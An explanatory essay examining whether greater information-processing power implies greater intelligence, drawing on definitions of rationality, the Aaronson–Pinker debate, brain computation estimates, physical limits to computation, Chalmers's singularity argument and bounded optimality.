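# Does More Information-Processing Power Mean More Intelligence?

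## What "more capable" and "more intelligent" can mean

An information processor is any physical system that turns inputs into outputs by computation, such as a brain or a computer. Human brains are limited in size and speed, and engineers can build machines that exceed those limits. Many people who write about AI conclude from this that machines more intelligent than any human are possible. Whether this follows depends on what "capable" and "intelligent" mean, and writers use both words in several ways.

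Suppose computer B performs a thousand times as many operations per second as computer A, and the two are otherwise alike. That isn't enough to tell whether B is more intelligent, because A might be playing grandmaster-level chess while B counts upwards from one. But if both run the same chess program with the same time limit, B will look further ahead in each position, and most people would expect it to win.

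### Three senses of "more capable"

Machine B has more computing power, meaning the operations per second, memory and internal communication speed available to an information processor. An engineer can measure these without knowing what the machine is for.

Some writers think a thousandfold gain in speed could be enough for superintelligence. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a 2022 exchange between a computer scientist and a psychologist, Aaronson imagined an AI that responds to every situation as Albert Einstein would, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster helps little, and what matters is knowing where to look. Thinking faster also doesn't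 make experiments run faster. Aaronson answered that his machine already knows where to look because it simulates Einstein, and that its speed is an additional advantage. This answers the objection about search but not the one about experiments. It also shows that the example depends heavily on Einstein's ability, which Aaronson assumed the machine had before he made it faster.

People who train language models often use "more capable" to mean better at predicting data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for tasks such as solving science problems and writing working code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model, before reinforcement learning, predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the model gave probability p to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log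 p, and developers average this over a long sample. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of eight means the model's average loss is the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely continuations. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because text to which it gives a high probability takes few bits to store.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training such a compressor, and that the other methods developers use mostly harness it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on how smart their systems may become. Pachocki's argument has a practical purpose because such an agreement would require a way to measure intelligence.

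"More capable" can also mean successful at more tasks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index that combines many benchmarks into a single score, because any one benchmark tends to become too easy within one to three years. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions and settled on their own: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, a system that succeeds at more tasks is more intelligent almost by definition, and the claim doesn't depend on any discovery about physics or hardware. It is not entirely true by definition, because somebody has to choose the tasks and a system can succeed through good equipment.

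The dispute is therefore about computing power and prediction, and whether a gain in either brings more success. Better prediction is linked to more success, but only loosely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Yet two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap that Lorica attributes largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 even predicts text better than o3 (a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902) but scores lower on the index (137 against 149), according to Anthropic figures cited in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Both comparisons are within one company, which matters because each developer measures loss with its own code.

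Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought the measure was highly useful but "missing at least half the picture".

### Intelligence as rational behaviour, and its rivals

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, sorts definitions of the field by two questions. Do they concern thinking or acting? And do they measure success against human beings or against an ideal of rationality? The answers combine in four ways:

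| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Build programs whose reasoning steps match those of human subjects | Draw correct conclusions by the rules of logic |
| Acting | Pass for a person in written conversation, as in Alan Turing's test | Choose the action with the best expected result |

Russell and Norvig prefer to define intelligence as rational action. Correct reasoning is one way to act well, but not the only way. Someone who touches a hot stove does better to pull the hand away by reflex than to deliberate. This example counts against simply equating intelligence with the amount of computation.

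In the debate with Aaronson, Pinker gave a similar definition of intelligence, roughly "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means carrying out computations that reflect how the world works, through logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularity. Pinker argued that the definition has to include the goal because the same basketball strategy is smart for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that "general intelligence" is an empty phrase. Legg and Hutter start from nearly the same ingredients but count success over a wide range of environments, which lets them treat intelligence as one general quantity. (A later section covers the formal measures built on this idea.) The two sides disagree about whether adding up such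 different successes yields anything meaningful.

Psychologists have often used "intelligence" to mean other things. Legg and Hutter quote Hans Eysenck, who distinguished intelligence A (the biology of the brain), B (its expression in everyday behaviour) and C (performance on psychometric tests). Joseph Peterson's definition fits intelligence A. He described a mechanism that brings the effects of many stimuli together into somewhat unified behaviour. Edwin Boring famously defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure.

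The mechanism view and the behaviour view disagree about cases like one in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook, in which a machine does no reasoning and looks up every move in an enormous table. If the table is right, the machine acts perfectly, so it counts as rational under a behavioural definition. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a kind of inner process will disagree. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any real machine that plays chess well has to compute its moves instead of looking them all up.

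Test scores have a different weakness. Pinker accepts *g*, the statistical factor that summarises how people's scores on different IQ subtests rise and fall together, as a meaningful variable. But *g* doesn't explain how intelligence works, just as horsepower is worth knowing about a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. The ways these scores correlate in humans also may not hold for machines.

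For comparing brains with computers, rational behaviour is the most workable of the three, since it applies to anything that acts, whatever it is made of. But someone outside the agent must supply the goal, and how intelligent the agent is judged to be depends on that goal. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Legg and Hutter, accepts the need for a goal, since the intelligence of an agent without one would have no observable consequences. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, went further and held that no behaviour is intelligent in itself, because the same action may count as intelligent or not depending on the context and on who judges. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) defines success relative to a particular class of tasks, which lets an observer rank two systems on that class without knowing how either works inside, although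 the ranking does not carry over to other classes.

### Program, policy, goal and environment

For example, a delivery robot's environment is everything outside it that determines what it observes and what its actions bring about, such as streets, traffic, weather and the people who open doors. Its goal is the standard its owner judges it by, such as the average time a parcel takes to arrive. A utility function states the goal precisely by giving each outcome a number. The robot doesn't need to contain any representation of the goal, just as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without representing that goal.

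The robot's policy is the rule that links everything it has observed to what it does next. Its program is the procedure its onboard computer runs, and running the program on that computer produces the policy. Much of the argument about computing power depends on the difference between the two.

Suppose the robot has fifteen parcels to deliver and needs the shortest route. There are about 1.3 trillion orders in which it could visit the addresses. If machine B runs a program that tries them all, checking a million orders a second, it will finish in fifteen days. Machine A manages only a thousand steps a second, but suppose it has a better program, which finds the shortest way to cover each small group of addresses, stores the answers, and uses them to solve larger groups. That takes about seven million steps, so machine A finishes in roughly two hours. With the better program, machine B would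 need about seven seconds.

All these combinations find equally short routes, but they produce different policies, because a policy covers what the robot does at every moment, including while it stands in the depot computing. A robot that computes for fifteen days before setting off has behaved badly, no matter how good its route is.

### Luck and power

Rational behaviour means choosing the action with the best expected result for the goal, given what the agent has observed. The actual result can be different. Say the robot has one parcel to deliver and two routes. The footbridge usually takes ten minutes, but one day in ten it is closed without warning, and the trip takes forty because the robot must turn back. The road always takes fifteen. The expected time by the bridge is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 minutes, so a robot whose owner cares about average time should take the bridge. That choice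 is still rational on a day when the bridge turns out to be closed, even though a robot that chose the road by tossing a coin would, by luck, arrive sooner.

Russell and Norvig describe a man who sees an old friend across an empty street, starts to cross, and dies when a cargo door falls off an airliner and hits him. Crossing was rational because he had no way to foresee the door. A man who steps into a busy road without looking and is hit by a lorry also fails to foresee the danger, but he acts irrationally, because looking would have improved his prospects with almost no effort. Gathering information is one of the actions a rational agent weighs.

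The same example shows how intelligence differs from power. A man in a steel cage strong enough to repel falling doors would have survived. Russell and Norvig remark that he would have been more successful but no more rational. Money, tools and allies, like the cage, expand what an agent can do or improve the results of its actions.

Definitions of intelligence that mention only achieving goals tend to miss this distinction. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argued that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel attributed real-world power mostly to having the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Inventing something important does not guarantee such power, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

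The objection is a good one against the loose definition, but much weaker against a definition based on how well an agent chooses among the actions open to it. Comparing a dictator with an engineer by that definition would mean imagining each in the other's position, which is hard in practice, partly because some people get their power by choosing well for years. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals in the world, a phrase Legg and Hutter include in their collection. On this view, a faster processor counts towards an agent's intelligence if it leads to better choices, while a longer arm or a larger bank balance does not, unless the agent spends the money on processors.

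In one sentence, then, the inference runs: since physics allows information processors with far more computing power than a human brain, it allows agents that behave more rationally than the ablest humans across a wide range of tasks. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a formula that shows how much the sentence takes for granted. They write the value of a program l, running on a machine M in an environment E, as

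V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E)).

Running the program l on the machine M produces a policy, Agent(l, M). Following that policy in the environment E leads to a sequence of events, which the utility function U scores. If the environment is uncertain, we average the scores across possible environments, weighted by their probabilities, so that the result doesn't depend on luck. How rationally an agent behaves depends on its computing power, program, goal and environment, but the premise about physics concerns only its computing power.

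## The argument from limited brains to superhuman intelligence

Written out in full, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human thought is information processing by a limited physical system, the brain.
2. Physics allows systems that process more information than a brain does, and process it faster.
3. More processing brings more intelligence.

Therefore, superhuman intelligence is possible.

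In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the second premise. They wrote that "there is no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to perform more advanced computations than human brains do. They also imagined such machines outsmarting financial markets and out-inventing human researchers. The absence of a physical barrier doesn't establish that machines could do these things, and they gave no separate argument for the premise that more processing brings more intelligence.

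The argument needs only a weak reading of that premise, on which there is at least one way to turn extra processing into extra intelligence, because its conclusion is only about what is possible. On a stronger reading, any machine that processes more than a brain is more intelligent than a brain, but the fast computer that only counts upwards refutes this.

### What a brain does in a second

A brain uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. It contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. A neuron can fire more than a hundred times a second, but Carlsmith estimates that the average is between 0.1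 and 1 spikes per second. Energy is one reason for the low rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Signals also travel slowly. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at around 120 metres a second, so a signal takes more than a millisecond to cross the brain. Light covers the same distance in half a nanosecond.

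To turn these figures into computing power, Carlsmith started with the number of synapses, which is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Multiplying by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. If all that matters about a spike is that it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount, a computer can represent it with one addition. Real synapses may be more complicated, and a model of the brain also has to cover learning and whether each neuron fires. Allowing for these, Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

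These figures estimate how much processing power would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough to build another, when a better engineer might use fewer. The estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and internal communication speed to keep its processors busy.

Some researchers give much higher estimates. Tim Dettmers estimated 10²¹ FLOP per second and, as *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* reports, concluded that computers would not reach that level this century. There is a physical reason to doubt a figure that high, at least as a count of the brain's own operations. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits a second. Dettmers's figure would put the brain within a factor of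 about ten of that limit, but one estimate that Carlsmith cites has neurons and synapses using at least 100,000 times the minimum energy. This disagreement hardly matters for the first premise, because the brain's computing power is finite on every estimate.

### Whether thought is computation

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives a reason to think a machine could do what a brain does. Like every other organ, the brain appears to consist of parts that obey physical laws. A computer can simulate such parts as closely as we like, and a close enough simulation will behave roughly as the original does.

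Several philosophers have denied that human thought is just a matter of following rules. In 1961 John Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human thought must be more than a set of rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules describe their own brain. The physicist Roger Penrose extended Lucas's argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist in manipulating symbols according to rules.

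Chalmers thinks all of these objections fail, but adds that the argument for superhuman machines can survive even if they succeed. Penrose and Dreyfus both accept that the brain may be a physical mechanism. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, or on networks of simple units instead of symbolic rules, engineers could try to build machines that depend on the same things. But if Penrose is right about the quantum processes, operations per second don't measure the resource that matters for thinking, and we learn very little by comparing a brain with an ordinary computer in FLOP.

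John Searle and Ned Block raised the separate worry that a machine could reproduce a person's behaviour without having a mind. In Searle's example, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list. Chalmers deals with both cases by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argues that a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The definition of intelligence as rational behaviour avoids the worry in the same way.

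That leaves people who believe that something non-physical acts on the brain and that no machine could imitate it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is non-physical but sees little evidence for this stronger claim, though he admits the matter isn't settled. Anyone who accepts the stronger claim can reject the first premise, on which the rest of the argument depends.

### How much computation physics allows

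Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the most that a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre box could ever do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to move from one state to another that is distinguishable from it, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. A computer with average energy E can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter holds E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total, because each of them then runs proportionally slower. Entropy puts a similar limit on memory, at about 10³¹ bits.

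Nobody knows how to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. Even if it made an error only once in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach these limits, however ingenious they become.

Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if nearly every atomic nucleus stored one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing. That is 10²³ times the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The comparison is rough, since one FLOP takes many of the elementary logical operations that Lloyd counts, but the gap would be enormous even if it took a million. The gap also remains with Dettmers's estimate in place of Carlsmith's.

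The argument fails if a brain simulation must include the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith cites an estimate that simulating this throughout a brain would take 10⁴³ FLOP per second. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, that would need at least a tonne of material working at its physical limit. People who expect brain simulation to be practical are therefore assuming that thought doesn't depend on most of the molecular detail.

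"More processing" can also refer to several different quantities. No signal travels faster than light, and in Lloyd's one-litre computer a signal would take about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip. Such a machine would suit work that splits into many independent parts, but it would have much less of an advantage on a long calculation in which each step needs a result from the other side. Large memories also take time to read. At a trillion bits a second, reading 10²³ bits one after another would take thousands of years.

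The second premise doesn't really depend on such exotic machines. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a second exchange with Pinker, Aaronson pointed out that human brains had to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry around and run on very little energy. None of these constraints applies to a building full of computers. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars to develop, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's range.

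### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson's simulated Einstein is the best defence of the premise that more processing brings more intelligence, because it assumes so little. Einstein's brain existed, whereas a sceptic could doubt that any program with better ideas than his exists. If brains compute, a machine could in principle simulate Einstein's neuron by neuron, and a faster machine could run the same simulation faster. In the formula V(l, M, E), the program l stays the same and only the machine M improves. A simulation running a thousand times faster than his brain would have in one year all the thoughts that Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak. Nobody recorded the detailed structure of his brain, but that does not affect the argument.

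Pinker replied that speed is not the same as quality. Einstein was not especially good at everything. He did less well in quantum physics, and in politics he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell proposed to secure world peace by threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it accepted such a government. Faster versions of these men would give the same advice in seconds. In Pinker's view, a brilliant mind is a mechanism that does particular things in particular ways.

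Aaronson's original scenario partly answers this objection, because it also includes sped-up simulations of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, each able to work with thousands of copies of themselves and of others. Such a group is a better candidate for superhuman intelligence than Einstein alone, because it would excel at a wider range of tasks. Its members could cover for each other's weaknesses in any subject that some human has been good at. But the group would have no expert to simulate for subjects that no human has been good at, which may include world peace.

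Pinker's and Aaronson's calculations about the search for theories are both correct, but they describe different programs. Pinker's program tries every theory, and if a theory takes n bits to write down, there are 2ⁿ candidates. Since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only ten bits longer in the same time. Aaronson's program simulates Einstein, so it would take the same shortcuts he did. Einstein needed about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and a simulation running a thousand times faster would need less than four days.

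Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who joined the discussion, raised the more troubling case of a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. If he were sped up a thousand times, he would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Yet nobody would say that Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than this man, and their IQs may have been about the same. Davis concluded that whatever made Einstein exceptional had little to do with speed. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have written the great papers of 1905 in a day and finished general relativity within a week, but doubted that anyone could say how much more he would have achieved.

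Aaronson had already conceded that Einstein might not have achieved much more in a thousand years than he did in his lifetime, but called this a radical position and not a reasonable default. The historical record supports the position more than that description suggests. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked, so extra time did not help him much there, although age may be part of the explanation.

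Even so, discovering relativity in a week would be an extraordinary achievement. Mateus Araújo, another participant, argued that the theory needed for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered special relativity 43 years before Einstein. If he is right, speed is most valuable when the evidence is already available and only the thinking remains.

Whether a speed-up counts as an increase in intelligence depends on the definition. Chalmers assumes that running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. If intelligence means rational behaviour, speed often counts, because an agent that reaches the right answer before a deadline does better than one that reaches it afterwards. Without a deadline, the fast Einstein and the slow one reach the same answers.

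### Building minds by a method that people can improve

Chalmers's own argument depends instead on whether people can create human-level AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because developers who reach human level with one of them can improve the algorithm, or run it for longer, to get beyond that level. Simulating brains is not enough, in his view, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation of a brain is no more intelligent than a less accurate one. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible either, since, as Chalmers notes, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children.

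One could resist this argument by claiming that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that they are at a local peak, with no easy path to greater intelligence. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit.

Some people deny that there is any single quantity called intelligence, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume one. It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that lets a system with more of it build systems with proportionately more G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as a kind of scientific reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. Humans must also be able to build something with more G than they have. Each generation then multiplies G by at least some fixed factor. If the factor is 1.1, G grows a hundredfold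 in 49 generations, and H rises with it.

Everything after the first step depends on the gains staying proportionate. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that G levels off about 21% above where it started. That would rule out an intelligence explosion but not superhuman intelligence, because a system that started at the level of the ablest humans would still end up about 21% above them.

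The link between G and H may also be weaker than it looks, since a machine could become a superb programmer without getting any better at making peace. Chalmers answers that the link only has to hold for some type of system, which designers could then choose to build. The programmer also doesn't need to have H itself, as long as better programmers are better at creating other systems that have it.

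Computing power plays a small part in this argument. Running a learning algorithm for longer takes more computing power, but finding a better algorithm may not, and in 2010 Chalmers thought that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. The argument therefore supports the possibility of superhuman intelligence, but it gives little support to the inference from larger and faster machines to greater intelligence.

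### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide, summarises three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in a 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

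Better hardware helps most directly with speed. Bostrom estimates that electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate two million times faster. More hardware also allows a larger collective, but this helps only when the work can be divided into parts. In the reading guide's example, someone who runs at ten times the normal speed will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one.

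Science offers some evidence about collectives, but it is hard to interpret. PhilGoetz, a commenter on the guide, counted discoveries in four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He thinks the scientific community can pay attention to only so much work, however many people produce it. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said the experiments needed for a publishable paper went from fairly simple to "insanely hard" within a few years. The counts don't show which explanation is right. Such lists may also include a similar number of advances from every period, whatever the real rate of progress. Still, it would be rash to assume that progress grows in proportion to the number of minds.

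No amount of hardware produces a quality superintelligence unless someone also finds the right program. Bostrom answers that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a fast enough group of ordinary minds could in time design a better kind of mind. This assumes that ordinary minds can find the design, given enough time.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there could be minds of a higher kind than ours. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal in this sense and that people can understand anything that can be understood. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his response to the suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He argues that if we lack only speed and memory, we can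 get them from computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. On this view, all universal thinkers can understand the same things, and their hardware differs only in speed and memory.

Deutsch attributes most differences in what people can do to their programs. When an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised tasks that some people cannot do, Deutsch allowed that brain damage can be a hardware problem, but said that an inability shared by 24% of the population must be due to software. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he also wrote that for most of the history of our species our ancestors "were barely people", although their brains were adequate. If so, much the same hardware supported both a very long period of near-stagnation and the discovery of quantum theory, which counts against the idea that processing power alone brings intelligence.

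A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no human has. How much someone can keep in mind would then limit which theories they can entertain. Pencil and paper add storage, but they don't increase how much a person can consider at once.

Time matters just as much. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's figure, a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 30 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. So even if Deutsch is right that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding, a machine that differed from us only in speed and memory could do things that nobody could match, or even check, in a lifetime.

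### Which machines, and when

If the brain is a physical mechanism that a machine can imitate, these arguments make a good case that some physically possible machine could run a program that behaves more rationally than the most capable humans across a wide range of tasks. They don't show that a particular machine will do so just because it has more computing power than a brain. Fugaku exceeded Carlsmith's whole range in 2020, but nobody had a program that would make it as intelligent as its operators.

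The nematode worm *C. elegans* is an even clearer case. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computers were far faster than they needed to be to simulate 302 neurons, but researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons do and lacked tools good enough to find out.

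The premises also don't imply a date. Chalmers lists predictions from people who accepted some version of the argument. I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021, and Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100. To turn estimates of the brain's computing power into a date, forecasters also need to estimate how hard it is to find the right programs.

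Pinker also pointed out, in his second exchange with Aaronson, that people in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but have never been built because they would be very difficult to make and not much use. In reply, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could fairly have said that even one of these would be very hard to achieve. That would have been good advice for engineers with a century of work ahead of them, but it would not have shown that the device was impossible.

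## What extra computing power guarantees when goal and environment are fixed

Economists traditionally modelled people as "economic man", who knows every available option, gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, and chooses the option with the best expected result. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, found no evidence that people do these calculations, or could do them, when a choice is at all complicated. He wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He treated a limit on how much an animal can compute as a restriction on what it can do, like a limit on how fast it can run.

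One way to cope with such limits is to settle for an outcome that is good enough. Someone selling a house may have to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. A seller who decides to take the first offer of at least $15,000 only has to check whether each offer meets that minimum. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to a clearly won position instead of scoring every possibility. There are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each side, and Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

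In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the agent's computing ability as the other. Scissors need both blades to cut, so we can't predict how well an agent will do from its computing ability without also knowing the task.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a related puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. Standard decision theory assumes that people know everything that follows logically from what they know. To comply with it, someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for this cost, but suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox.

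### Bounded optimality

Deciding how long to think about a problem also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian point out that this decision is often harder than the original problem. In 1995 they proposed avoiding this difficulty by judging an agent's whole program instead of each separate act of thinking.

A perfectly rational agent follows the policy with the highest expected score of all policies, including those that no machine can produce. A tournament chess program could in principle find the best move by searching to the end of the game, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program would lose on time, so searching to the end isn't the best policy.

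Russell and Subramanian therefore consider only the policies that a machine M can actually produce, which they call feasible:

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

This is a much stricter condition than being computable. A policy is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible only if the machine gives that output on time. A program is bounded optimal for M in environment E if no other program that M can run has a higher value:

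l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

The machine can always meet this standard, unlike perfect rationality. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one gets the best expected results under tournament conditions, although nobody knows which one it is.

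### The guarantee

Suppose that machine M′ can produce every policy that M can. Then the best policy on M is also available on M′, so the best policy on M′ must score at least as high:

If Feasible(M) ⊆ Feasible(M′), then max V(f, E) over Feasible(M′) ≥ max V(f, E) over Feasible(M).

This holds for any goal and environment, as long as both stay the same when we change machines, because adding options to a list can't make the best option worse.

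A faster copy of the same machine meets the condition because it can run the old program and pause after each step, and a copy with more memory meets it because it can leave the extra memory unused. Machines of different designs may not meet it. A computer with a thousand slow processors may perform more operations per second than a computer with one fast processor but be slower on calculations that can't be split up. Each machine can produce policies that the other can't, so there is no guarantee in either direction.

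The guarantee holds for all goals and environments only if M′ can produce every policy that M can. Suppose M can produce a policy that M′ can't. We could then choose a goal that rewards an agent for doing exactly what this policy does, and a mixture of environments that covers the situations in which the policies of M′ act differently. M would get a perfect score and M′ would not. The same construction shows that if M′ can produce every policy that M can and at least one more, it dominates M, provided each machine runs the best program for each case.

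### The value of information

There is a similar guarantee for free information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent can always expect to do at least as well by making a free observation before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the probability of observation k multiplied by the expected utility of action j after that observation. Then

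Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each observation, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. An agent that looks can always ignore what it sees, so the left side can't be smaller.

The delivery robot from the first section did best by taking the footbridge, which averaged 13 minutes, compared with 15 by road. If it can check instantly whether the bridge is open, it can cross in 10 minutes when it is and take the road on the one day in ten when it isn't, which averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5 minutes. If the road took only 5 minutes, the robot would take it whatever it learned, so checking wouldn't shorten the trip. If the road took 15 minutes but checking took 3, the average would be 13.5 minutes, so the robot would do better to head for the footbridge without checking.

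Torsell traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson imagined a playing card face down. The probability that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But someone who sees a mark on its back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are face cards, should say 1/5. Both answers are correct given the evidence they use, so it isn't obvious why the second should be better. Hosiasson answered that people who bet using more evidence can expect to win at least as much as those who use less.

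Good's theorem assumes that looking takes no time or other resources and doesn't change anything that affects whether the action succeeds. If a question about the bridge prompted the keeper to close it, the robot might do better not to ask. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false", partly for this reason and partly because of the proof's other presuppositions. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible existing decision theories, the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that the chance of a closed bridge is between 5% and 30%.

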